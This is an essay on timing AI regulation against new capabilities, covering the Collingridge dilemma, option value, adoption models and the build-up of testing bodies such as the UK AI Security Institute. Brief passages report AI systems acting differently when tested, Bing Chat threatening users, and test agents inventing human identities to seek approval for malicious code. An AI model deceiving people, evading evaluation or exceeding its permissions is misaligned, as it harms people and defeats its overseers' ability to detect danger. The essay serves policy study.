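# When to Regulate AI: Timing Governance Against the Arrival of New Capabilities

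## The timing problem in governing AI

Governments make laws on artificial intelligence (AI) without knowing what AI systems will be able to do a few years later. Suppose a legislature fears a capability that no system yet has, such as guiding a novice through every step of making a biological weapon. The legislature can write rules now, with little evidence about how such a system would work, who would run it or what would stop it. Or it can wait until the system exists and legislate with better evidence, but the system may cause harm before the law takes effect.

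Chesterman's *When to Regulate AI* argues that the question about a new technology is now when to regulate it, not whether. In China, for example, a 2017 State Council plan forecast the country's first AI laws and regulations for 2025, though laws adopted in 2021 and 2022 already covered some of the same issues.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge gave the problem its standard form, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that to avoid harm from a technology, people must know that it has or will have harmful effects, and they must be able to change it. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. A technology is easy to change in its early years, but nobody knows enough about its effects then to justify changing it. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

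Collingridge's own example was the car (Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they could not foresee air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Those effects are now obvious, but changing how cars are designed and used is slow and expensive. Even a British Royal Commission that studied the dangers of motor vehicles in 1906 judged the main one to be the dust they threw up, Chesterman notes. Transport now produces about a quarter of the world's energy-related carbon dioxide emissions.

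A technology becomes harder to control as other things come to depend on it, because changing it means changing them too. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the warning signs he drew from cases such as nuclear power, high-rise housing and the US space shuttle: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and reliance on specialised infrastructure. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, show at least the last two. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, report that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, and that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. But a developer can withdraw or retrain a model far faster than a utility can rebuild a power station, unless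 the developer has already released the model for anyone to copy.

Critics have found the dilemma less severe than its two-sided form suggests. Croy's main objection is that knowledge comes by degrees. He doubts that the electric car was new in 1990 in the sense that the car was new in 1908, because people in 1990 could forecast its effects much more accurately, though not completely. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, add that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. A legislature therefore has to ask which effects it can already predict, and how well, before it concludes that the dilemma applies.

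Collingridge himself did not think control was hopeless. He advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes are found quickly and cost little to undo. Croy replies that making decisions easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can work out how much to spend without some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. In 1908, for example, no one could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution. Croy's reply seems right as far as it goes, and it means that even a government that only wants to stay flexible needs a rough forecast of harm.

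Rivalry between states can worsen regulators' early ignorance about AI. In *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, Shen argues that governments shape their AI laws for strategic advantage in the name of a broadly defined national security, and that this distorts what regulators in one country can learn from another. On this view, part of the uncertainty comes from policy and would remain even if the technology stopped changing.

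### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, attribute it both to faster progress in science and computing and to slower responses from legislatures, agencies and courts. Rules often describe a technology as it exists when they are written, then become outdated as it changes. This has happened repeatedly with privacy rules, because the practices they restrict keep changing until the wording no longer covers them.

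Even quite predictable change can stop a statute from working as intended. The US Congress once tied a set of clean-air requirements to the ozone standard then in force and made no allowance for a change in that standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update it periodically.

The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma have different causes and solutions, though people often conflate them. A legislature that could pass any law overnight would have solved the pacing problem. It would still face the dilemma, because acting quickly would not help it learn the harms of a technology that few people had used. A legislature that understands the harms well but needs four years to pass and enforce a law has a pacing problem, because the technology may have changed by the time the law is enforced. Better forecasting and testing help with the dilemma,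 while faster procedures and rules that officials can update help with the pacing problem. AI policy needs both kinds of solution, since the effects of frontier models are uncertain and the models change within months.

### Acting too early and acting too late

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: acting early can entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

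A rule that comes too early costs money whether or not the danger appears. It may also target the wrong danger. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser (2026) recall in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* that in the early days of steam trains, the authorities worried that passengers would die from lack of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the pressure vessels that were exploding. An early rule can also set a country back. Chesterman writes that after the United States limited stem cell research in 2001, its researchers fell behind those abroad. Finally, firms and voters who pay for a rule that looks pointless may turn against it, and against later rules they would otherwise have accepted.

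Acting too late allows harm that a rule could have prevented, and a good safety record gives little warning of that harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings before the tenth, in 1986. Delay also gives an industry time to defend its position. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the tobacco industry, where suppressing independent research limited consumers' choices, weakened state efforts to protect them and led to expensive litigation.

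Late action can also mean panic legislation, which lawmakers write in haste after a shock. One example is the British response to the Luddites, which Peter French recounts in his foreword to the volume by Marchant and colleagues. Starting in November 1811, English weavers who called themselves followers of General Ludd smashed some 1,100 textile machines in about three months. The government made machine-breaking a hanging offence and sent in the army. The law protected the machines but did nothing about the lost livelihoods that had set off the attacks.

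*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that acting too late often does more harm than acting too early. Early measures, such as extra guardrails after a worrying test result, tend to add burdens one at a time. The harms of delay can multiply, because a failure in an AI system that runs critical infrastructure can spread to other systems that depend on it. The argument holds only where AI systems are tightly connected to others, as the paper recognises. It also understates the harm of acting too early, because a poorly targeted rule can become hard to remove, and its harms then compound too.

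Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser argue that governments need not choose between bad rules now and no control later, because lawmakers can revise the rules they pass. But they concede that agreement on regulation is hard to win and that rules are more likely to persist than to be reviewed, so the first attempt still matters a good deal. They also insist that doing nothing is a decision, since the technology keeps developing.

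### Capability arrival

Regulation is early or late relative to capability arrival, the date when AI systems can first do a specified thing that matters for policy, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack unaided. Each capability has its own date because AI systems are uneven. Bengio and colleagues, for example, describe leading systems that answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in an image. A law meant to take effect when "advanced AI" as a whole arrives therefore has no definite start date.

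Before a capability arrives, lawmakers have only a range of possible dates, some likelier than others, mainly because the speed of progress is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow or level off, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. The dates also depend on how the capability is defined. An attack in which AI tools assist a human team comes earlier than one with no human help, and people will disagree about what makes an attack "serious".

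Some uncertainty remains even after a capability has arrived. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Testing has also become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

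The range of dates on which a capability might arrive affects when a legislature needs to act. Suppose the legislature thinks 2032 is the most likely year but sees a one-in-five chance that the capability arrives within two years. Suppose also that a testing body has a lead time of two years, where lead time is the period from the decision to create a rule or institution to the day it works. Even if the legislature starts today, it runs a one-in-five risk of being late, and every month of delay adds to that risk. If it looks only at 2032, it will overlook this risk and think it has time to spare.

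### Capacity, process rules and substantive rules

Governments can build capacity, impose process rules or impose substantive rules, and the right time for each depends in a different way on when new AI capabilities arrive. Much of the argument about timing instead treats "regulation" as one thing with one right date.

Building capacity means hiring staff, learning to test models and obtaining the legal powers to act. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is an example. The case for starting early is strongest for building capacity, because skilled teams take time to assemble and are useful under most forecasts. A government needs them both to find out whether a danger is real and to respond to it. There is a modest risk of paying for an agency that has little to do.

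A process rule requires developers to produce, keep or disclose information about risks. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated Frontier AI Safety Frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how the companies plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. Most such efforts are voluntary. A law that requires developers to publish a framework is a process rule and does not ban any model.

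Process rules are best adopted before the evidence is complete, because they help to supply it. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users after its launch in February 2023. Microsoft patched the system but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so outside researchers could not learn from it. A duty to report incidents would have made that information available. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, likewise recommends that policymakers seek more transparency and reporting from frontier developers. Process rules can still come too early in one sense, if lawmakers demand information that turns out to be useless and developers waste effort supplying it.

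A substantive rule limits what developers may train, release or use. Chesterman proposes one that would limit the kinds of AI system developers may build, to guard against systems that nobody can contain or control. To enforce it, a regulator would have to define "uncontrollable" and decide how to test for it, and a mistake could ban harmless systems or miss dangerous ones. Substantive rules therefore gain most from waiting, provided they take effect before the capability arrives. The exception is a rule against harm too grave to correct afterwards. Chesterman accepts that a true threat to human existence could justify a research ban similar to the restrictions on biological weapons. When he wrote, no major jurisdiction had supported such a ban, either because the threat did not seem immediate or because of fears that the research would move elsewhere.

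### The main positions

Those who favor acting early argue that the harm from delay can multiply and that early design choices last. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the example of the internet, where initial technical decisions persisted even as risks emerged. Those who favor waiting want evidence of harm before government imposes new limits. Governor Gavin Newsom of California took this position when he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 and called for an approach grounded in "empirical evidence and science". Others, including Casper and colleagues, would build capacity and impose process rules now and decide on limits later. The proposal known as "radical optionality" is similar. Waiting and building capacity are closer than the rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and colleagues, whose 2024 article is a leading statement of the evidence-first view, reserve their high standard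 of proof for "highly committal policy" and call for incident reporting and monitoring in the same article. The sharper disagreement is over substantive rules, and over how much evidence a legislature should demand when that evidence may arrive together with the harm.

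## Weighing action now against waiting

A legislature that delays a law may learn something that changes its mind, which matters most when the law would be hard to undo. Economists use the term "option value" for the gain from keeping such a decision open. They developed the idea for decisions about forests and factories, and writers on AI have since applied it to regulation.

### Where option value comes from

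Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their argument with a tract of land that its owner can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and nobody knows how much the land will be worth in either state until the second period begins. An owner who preserves the land in the first period can then choose whichever use turns out better, but an owner who has already developed it no longer has that choice.

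Suppose development will be worth 10 in the second period, and preservation will be worth either 0 or 18, with equal chances. Preservation is worth 9 on average, so an owner who must choose the second-period use in advance develops the land and gets 10. An owner who can wait to learn what preservation is worth gets 10 half the time and 18 the other half, or 14 on average. The option value is the difference, 4. In general, it is the average payoff from choosing after the values are known, minus the highest average payoff available from choosing beforehand, and it is never negative. The owner must still weigh it against whatever early development would have earned in the first period.

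In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) studied a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are not averse to risk. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found that subjects' choices in an experiment strongly supported Henry's prediction that people who expect more information will commit themselves less today.

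Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the argument to business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that can build a factory now or later holds something like a financial option, a right to buy at a set price without having to. Building the factory uses up the option, so a project can be profitable on average and still be worth delaying. Fisher shows that this theory and the environmental one are formally the same.

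Dixit and Pindyck's theory applies when a decision is at least partly irreversible, its rewards are uncertain and its timing is flexible. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* extends it to regulation, on the grounds that governments rarely repeal regulations. Fisher adds that the option to postpone has value only if the decision maker learns by waiting and can still act afterwards. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. That assumption is doubtful for AI, because some harms become visible only when people use a system.

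### Two irreversibilities

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998 working paper; journal version 2000) describes two effects of pollution laws that are hard to reverse. A power company that fits scrubbers to its chimneys cannot recover the money if the pollution turns out to be harmless, and this sunk cost is a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years, so a government that acts now prevents damage that it could not reverse later. This "sunk benefit" is a reason to act sooner. A conventional comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out both effects.

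In Pindyck's main numerical example, the government must spend $2 billion, which it cannot recover, to end emissions of a pollutant. Under a conventional test, it would adopt the policy once each ton in the environment did $16 of harm a year. But the harm per ton changes unpredictably, typically by about 20 percent a year, and might fall. Pindyck calculates that, given this uncertainty, the government should wait until the harm reaches $32. When the harm is $20, where the example starts, acting at once brings a net gain of about $0.5 billion, but the option to act later is worth $0.78 billion. If the harm typically changes by 40 percent a year, the government should wait until it reaches about $60.

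In Pindyck's models, more uncertainty always means more delay, because a government that adopts a policy to cut emissions commits itself to all its future costs, while a government that waits another month adds only a month of emissions. He concedes that treating all policy costs as sunk may be extreme. He cites work by Charles Kolstad in which a policy has no sunk cost and the prospect of learning quickly is a reason to pollute less now. When Kolstad made some of the cost sunk, that prospect could be a reason to pollute either less or more now.

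The claim that a short delay matters little holds only if harm builds up gradually. Some harms from AI, such as errors in automated hiring, may build up this way. A month's delay could matter far more if a dangerous capability might arrive within that month and a single incident could do most of the damage. Pindyck's result is therefore a poor guide to sudden harms.

### A break-even rule

A simple rule brings the two irreversibilities together. It uses five quantities:

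- p is the chance that the dangerous capability ever arises.
- H is the loss if it arrives with no rule in force.
- K is the cost of an early rule that proves needless.
- e is the share of the loss that an early, immature rule prevents.
- q is the chance that a capability which does arise arrives before a later rule works.

A legislature that waits suffers a loss only if the danger is real and arrives too soon, so its expected loss is pqH. If a legislature acts early and the danger arrives soon, the immature rule lets some of the harm through, which gives an expected loss of pq(1 − e)H. If the danger never arises, the legislature has imposed a needless rule, at an expected cost of (1 − p)K. Acting early is therefore better when

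pqH > pq(1 − e)H + (1 − p)K,

which simplifies to

q > (1 − p)K / (peH).

The right-hand side is the break-even value of q. It rises with the odds against the danger and with the cost of a needless rule relative to the harm. It falls as the early rule becomes more effective.

Suppose that p is 0.2, H is 100 and K is 10. If the early rule would prevent all the harm, the break-even value is 0.4, so the legislature should act now if it thinks the chance that the capability would arrive before a later rule is above 40 percent. If the early rule would prevent only half the harm, the break-even value is 0.8. Cutting K to 1 lowers these values to 0.04 and 0.08.

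The choice between acting early and waiting depends heavily on the cost K. Suppose q is 0.5 and the early rule is half effective. The expected loss is 10 from waiting and 13 from acting early, so the legislature should wait. Of that 13, 5 is harm the rule fails to prevent and 8 is the expected cost of a needless rule. If K is 1, the expected loss from acting early is only 5.8, so the legislature should act early.

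If the break-even value is above 1, no forecast of arrival dates could justify the early rule. For example, when p is 0.05, K is 10, e is 0.5 and H is 100, the value is 3.8. Raising H to 1,000 lowers it to 0.38. People who agree on the odds and the cost of regulation can therefore still disagree about timing because they disagree about how bad the worst case would be.

### When the assumptions fail

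The decision rule assumes that waiting reveals whether the danger is real, that a mature regulation then replaces the early one, and that a regulation which proves necessary costs the same whenever it starts. It also leaves out politics. Each of these simplifications can change whether the rule favors acting now or waiting.

The legislature may learn little by waiting. Suppose waiting settles the question only half the time, and a legislature still in doubt passes the later rule anyway. Waiting then avoids a needless rule half as often, and the break-even value of q halves. If waiting reveals nothing, the break-even value is zero and the legislature should act at once, consistent with Fisher's point that postponement has no value without learning.

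An early rule may also stay in place after a better one becomes available. Suppose there is an even chance that a half-effective rule blocks its mature replacement. The legislature then risks losing half of H even if the capability arrives late. The break-even value rises only from 0.8 to 0.87 for the expensive rule, but from 0.08 to 0.39 for the cheap one. Low cost is therefore a much weaker argument for an early rule that could block a better one.

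Even if the danger is real, an early rule makes firms comply for extra years. Including a cost of 5 for those years raises the break-even value for the expensive, half-effective rule from 0.8 to 0.9.

Backlash could leave a country with no rule at all. Suppose an early rule has a one-in-ten chance of leading its opponents to repeal it and block any successor. If that happened, the country would face all of H, however late the capability arrived. With this risk included, the break-even value becomes 0.91 for the expensive rule and 0.25 for the cheap one. Repeal does less damage if the legislature can still pass the later rule. It reduces the share of harm that the early rule prevents, but it also ends the cost of a needless rule sooner.

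| Case (p = 0.2, H = 100) | Break-even q, K = 10 | Break-even q, K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Early rule prevents all the harm | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Early rule prevents half the harm | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Half the harm, and waiting settles the question half the time | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Half the harm, and an even chance that the rule blocks a better one | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Half the harm, and a one-in-ten chance of backlash that leaves no rule | 0.91 | 0.25 |

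Waiting also carries the political risk that the later rule never passes. The legislature should therefore estimate the chance that the capability arrives with no mature rule working, whatever the reason. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the capability arrives before a later rule could work, and a 0.2 chance that the later rule never passes. The combined chance is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.44. If the break-even value is 0.4, counting the political risk changes the legislature's decision from waiting to acting now.

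### Formal models of AI

Economists have modelled the same choice in more detail. They mostly ask how fast society should adopt AI, and then which policies would produce that pace.

Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning that it proves to have many harmful uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become. As time passes without a disaster, people grow more confident that none will come.

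They find that society should adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up once it is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. In their illustration, the initial chance of disaster is 20 percent, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Twenty years without one would therefore lower the estimated chance to about 8 percent. They also assume that half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back after a disaster, and that the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

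A more productive technology calls for slower adoption only when the damage from a disaster would exceed the technology's benefit. Faster growth makes a future disaster more damaging and also means a short delay sacrifices little of the long-run benefit. If the damage would be smaller than the benefit, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner, though still gradually.

Private firms adopt too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A government could correct this with a separate tax for each sector, if it knew enough. Otherwise, it could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk had fallen. Option value therefore supports early restrictions here, because society may be unable to reverse adoption. Regulation has no sunk cost in the model, so the model includes only one of Pindyck's two irreversibilities.

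Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. They say that their conclusions depend on such assumptions, and that early use might help people learn. They also say that faster adoption could become optimal if regulation could prevent misuse. Because they describe the uncertainty about the model's parameters as huge, their figures of 40 and 60 years are best read as an illustration.

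*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) centers on the speed of learning. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) groups Gans's work with models of learning by doing, in which people discover a technology's effects by using it more, and Acemoglu and Lensman's with models of learning by waiting. If people learn only by doing, a government that holds AI back also delays the evidence it is waiting for. Early use is then valuable for the evidence it provides, as long as someone is watching for harm and people can still undo what they have adopted.

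Koh and Sanguanmoo combine both kinds of learning. In their model, an AI firm decides how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator about whether the technology is good or bad. It is also more willing than society to take risks, because it escapes some of the harm or captures more of the gain. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the firm has learned or what it wants.

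The best policy is an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on the scale of the technology at each date, which the regulator adjusts as new information arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology and had only its own information. No other policy guarantees society a better worst-case result. The firm may still go slower, to keep its options open in case of bad news, and society then does at least as well as it would at the cap. The regulator also never has a reason to abandon this policy later, which matters because firms may ignore a policy they expect to change.

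Koh and Sanguanmoo add that slower scaling gives governments time to build institutions and researchers time to reduce the risks. But the regulator in their model can observe the technology's scale and enforce a strict cap from the first day. In practice someone has to build that ability first, so the model understates how early preparation must begin. The model also has only one firm, so it leaves out competitive pressure.

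The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts built models in which teams race for a large prize, which Han (2023) summarises in *Evolutionary game theory*. In each round, teams choose whether to follow safety precautions, which cost money and slow them down. Some teams stay safe only as long as their rivals do. In simulations with 100 teams, strategies that do well spread through the group.

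Regulation helps only when the risk of disaster falls within a middle range. If skipping precautions makes a team s times as fast, the range runs from 1 − 1/s to 1 − 1/(3s). When s is 1.5, that is about 33 to 78 percent. Within this range, everyone would be better off if all the teams took precautions, but teams that skip them win. Below it, the benefits of speed outweigh the risk to society. Above it, teams that take precautions win without regulation.

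Whether to regulate also depends on the length of the race. When a team can win quickly, those that ignore precautions are bound to win, and Han concludes that governments should regulate them. In a long race, teams can respond to each other's shortcuts, so the winners behave unsafely only when the risk is low. Punishing every shortcut would then sometimes suppress useful innovation, as it did in the simulations whenever the gains from speed outweighed the risk. Han suggests letting companies voluntarily make binding safety agreements and punishing only those that break them.

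These results suggest that the decision to regulate early should depend partly on how long the race is expected to last. But Han acknowledges that a regulator must also estimate how risky and how profitable the shortcuts are, and that the data for this are usually missing at an early stage. Regulators who use the model therefore still face the Collingridge dilemma.

### Does option value favour waiting?

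In *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, Rinehart (2025) argues that regulators hold an option, since they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. He concludes that the best response to a widening gap between technology and law is often to wait and see where problems arise.

Rinehart is right that a new rule uses up some flexibility, especially because rules are hard to repeal. But he considers only the irreversibility of the policy. Unlike a financial option, which stays open until a known date and is not weakened by waiting, a legislature's option to act can disappear without notice. While the legislature waits, a developer may release a model that nobody can recall, or a system may become entrenched in the way Collingridge described. The argument for waiting holds only if the legislature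 can still act effectively later.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* compares AI with a pandemic, in which border closures work best before the disease has spread, when governments know least about it. The comparison fits a capability that spreads quickly through copied models better than it fits a faulty product that one company can withdraw.

Rinehart replies to such worries that the United States already has the tools it needs. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, and also cites consumer protection and product recall powers. In the break-even rule, existing law reduces H, because a country without a new AI statute still has other laws. This is a good reason to wait when those laws cover the harm, as with fraud or discrimination, but a weaker one when the harm would be sudden and permanent, since recalls and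 lawsuits come afterwards.

He also writes that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Even someone who wants to postpone limits on AI therefore has a reason to build the capacity to detect dangers early, because a legislature without it learns little by waiting.

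## How long national regulators and testing bodies take to build

A legislature that wants a regulator to be working before a capability arrives needs to estimate how long the regulator will take to build, to know when to start. Winter and Bullock (2026) write in the essay *Radical Optionality* that recruiting scarce experts, establishing secure testing and designing lawful powers takes years. The records of US agencies and of the first AI testing bodies allow more precise estimates, from about one year for a testing team to more than seven for a contested safety rule.

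### The stages of lead time

A new body first needs a mandate from a statute or ministerial decision. It then needs a budget, staff, secure facilities and access to the models it will test. A body that regulates as well as tests must also write rules and bring a first case against a firm that breaks them.

Some of these stages can run in parallel. Suppose a statute takes 12 months to pass, hiring takes 9, building secure facilities takes 12, rulemaking takes 30 and the first enforcement case takes 12. One after another, the stages take 75 months. If the agency hires, builds and writes rules at the same time once the statute passes, they take 54, because only rulemaking, the slowest of the three, adds to the total. Each month cut from rulemaking would then bring the first case a month closer, but finishing the facilities early would save no time. In practice the stages overlap less, because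 an agency needs at least a few staff before it can draft anything.

A body that only tests models is usually delayed by hiring specialist staff and getting access to models, while a regulator is usually delayed by rulemaking or by waiting for its statute to pass. A government can avoid the wait for a statute by creating a testing team through a ministerial decision, as Britain did, but that team has no power to compel anyone.

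### Slow rulemaking

In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. A standard took an average of seven years and nine months to go from OSHA's first public notice to the final rule. The quickest took 15 months, and the slowest, on scaffolding, took 19 years.

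On average, OSHA spent about 54 months preparing a standard before formally proposing it, and another 39 turning the proposal into a final rule. During preparation, it had to show that the standard was technically and economically feasible in every affected industry. Its staff generally relied on employers to let them in to collect the evidence. An industry survey took at least a year to develop and clear with the White House budget office.

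The experts and officials GAO interviewed attributed the delays mainly to procedural requirements added since 1980, changes in OSHA's priorities, and the relatively demanding test that courts apply to its rules. The average time to issue a rule rose from 70 months in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the 2000s.

The overall average leaves out standards that OSHA had not finished when GAO reported, such as a silica standard its staff had worked on since 1997. But OSHA is also slower than other American agencies. According to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012), the auditors found that its process took about 50 percent longer than the Environmental Protection Agency's and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department's. That implies about five years for the EPA and four or less for the Transportation Department.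 Four or five years is probably a better starting guess for a technical safety rule than OSHA's eight.

Deadlines seem to speed up standard-setting. Congress or the courts set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, which took 55 months on average. But Congress also excused OSHA from some procedures for at least three of the nine, so the deadlines don't fully explain their speed. Moving fast also carried a legal risk. A court later struck down all of the fastest standard in the sample, a 1989 update of the limits on workers' exposure to hazardous substances.

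OSHA can also issue temporary standards in an emergency. As of 2012, it had not issued one since 1983, because it found the evidence the law required too difficult to compile. An AI regulator with emergency powers would face the same problem if it had to prove a grave danger before using them.

### Two agencies built quickly

Congress can build an agency much faster when it wants to. President George W. Bush signed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act on 19 November 2001, ten weeks after the September 11 attacks. The Act created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and gave it one year to put federal screeners in commercial airports. The TSA met that deadline by hiring tens of thousands of people for more than 400 airports.

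The attacks had made Congress willing to accept almost any tradeoff, so it freed the TSA from many federal rules on hiring and pay and let it issue urgent security rules without first asking for public comment. Screeners could also be recruited quickly because private companies were already running the checkpoints and new hires needed only weeks of training.

The rushed hiring was expensive. A contract with NCS Pearson to recruit screeners grew from $104 million to $741 million in less than a year, and federal auditors later questioned about $300 million of the spending. The TSA put some screeners to work before it had finished checking their backgrounds, and afterwards dismissed more than 1,000 because of what the checks found. Installing equipment took longer than hiring screeners, and Congress had to give some airports up to another year to install machines that scan checked bags for explosives.

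The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is a closer parallel to an AI regulator, because it needed specialists and had to write complicated rules. The Dodd-Frank Act created the bureau on 21 July 2010, and it opened exactly one year later. Congress transferred powers and some staff to it from seven other agencies, so it could enforce existing consumer laws before it had written any rules of its own. Its money came from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, so it did not have to wait for Congress to approve a budget each year.

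Even with these advantages, the bureau took two years after the Act to announce its first public enforcement action, against the bank Capital One. It issued its main early mortgage rule, which requires lenders to check that borrowers can repay, in January 2013. The rule took effect a year later, three and a half years after the Act.

For part of this period, the bureau had no director. Senators who objected to its design blocked the president's nominee, and the bureau could not use its full powers over lenders other than banks until Obama appointed Richard Cordray without their consent in January 2012. The bureau's independence helped it start quickly but also led to years of litigation. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Congress had protected the director too strongly from dismissal, and it did not confirm that the bureau's funding was lawful until 2024.

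The TSA and the CFPB each took about a year to open, which suggests that a determined government can set up a large organisation in that time. Neither example is evidence that a government can write and enforce new technical rules as quickly. The CFPB took two to three and a half years to do that, even with powers transferred from other agencies and a guaranteed income.

### The AI testing bodies

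The British government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute (AISI) that November. It did this without a statute. According to its own list of milestones, AISI formed a partnership with its US counterpart and publicly released Inspect, its software for testing models, in April 2024. AISI published its first test results in May 2024, 13 months after the government announced the taskforce.

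In February 2025, the Technology Secretary changed the institute's name to the AI Security Institute, as The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports. He gave it a new team on criminal misuse, and his department said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. The mandate could be changed quickly because no statute fixed it, but a later minister could change it again just as easily.

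By May 2026, the institute had roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government backing, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. It recruited staff from universities, technology companies and the intelligence agencies. In April 2026, the US developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. The institute published its findings on Mythos six days later.

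Its tests have since become harder. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, describes two cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. A newer version of Mythos completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. In August 2026, the institute disclosed that during its tests, agents running on two leading models had taken deceptive actions that nobody had requested. The Indian Express reported that one agent had invented online identities to pose as a human while it sought approval to run malicious code on a live website. The institute stopped the agents, but the episode shows that a testing body has to keep improving its secure facilities as models improve.

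The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to their models in August 2024. It published its first model test, run jointly with the British institute, in November 2024. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Indian Express puts its funding for 2026 at about $10 million. The British figure seems to be a total rather than one year's budget, so the two are not directly comparable, but the British institute is clearly much better funded.

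The European Commission created its AI Office in January 2024 and announced that it would employ 140 people. Unlike the British and American bodies, the office enforces a statute, the EU AI Act. The Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began in August 2026. That was about 31 months after the Commission created the office and more than five years after it proposed the Act in April 2021.

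| Stage | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Taskforce, April 2023; institute, November 2023; new name and focus, February 2025 | Institute, November 2023; new name, June 2025 | Commission decision, January 2024; AI Act in force, August 2024 |
| Money | £100 million at the start; £360 million by May 2026 | About $10 million for 2026 | Commission funds |
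| Staff | About 100, May 2026 | Staff of a federal standards agency | 140 planned, May 2024 |
| Access to models | Voluntary, from the Bletchley summit of November 2023 | Voluntary agreements, August 2024 | Legal duties on developers, August 2025 |
| First published tests or guidance | Test results, May 2024 | Joint test with the UK, November 2024 | Code of practice for developers, July 2025 |
| Power to compel developers | None by November 2026 | None of its own | August 2026 |

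The British and American institutes each took about a year to publish a first test, although the American one had far less money, so money cannot have been the main obstacle at that stage. It probably does affect how many models a body can test and how thoroughly. Europe took longer mainly because lawmakers had to negotiate a statute and then gave companies time to comply. A government that wants both early tests and enforceable rules can set up a testing team by executive decision while its legislature works on the statute.

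### Testing without legal power

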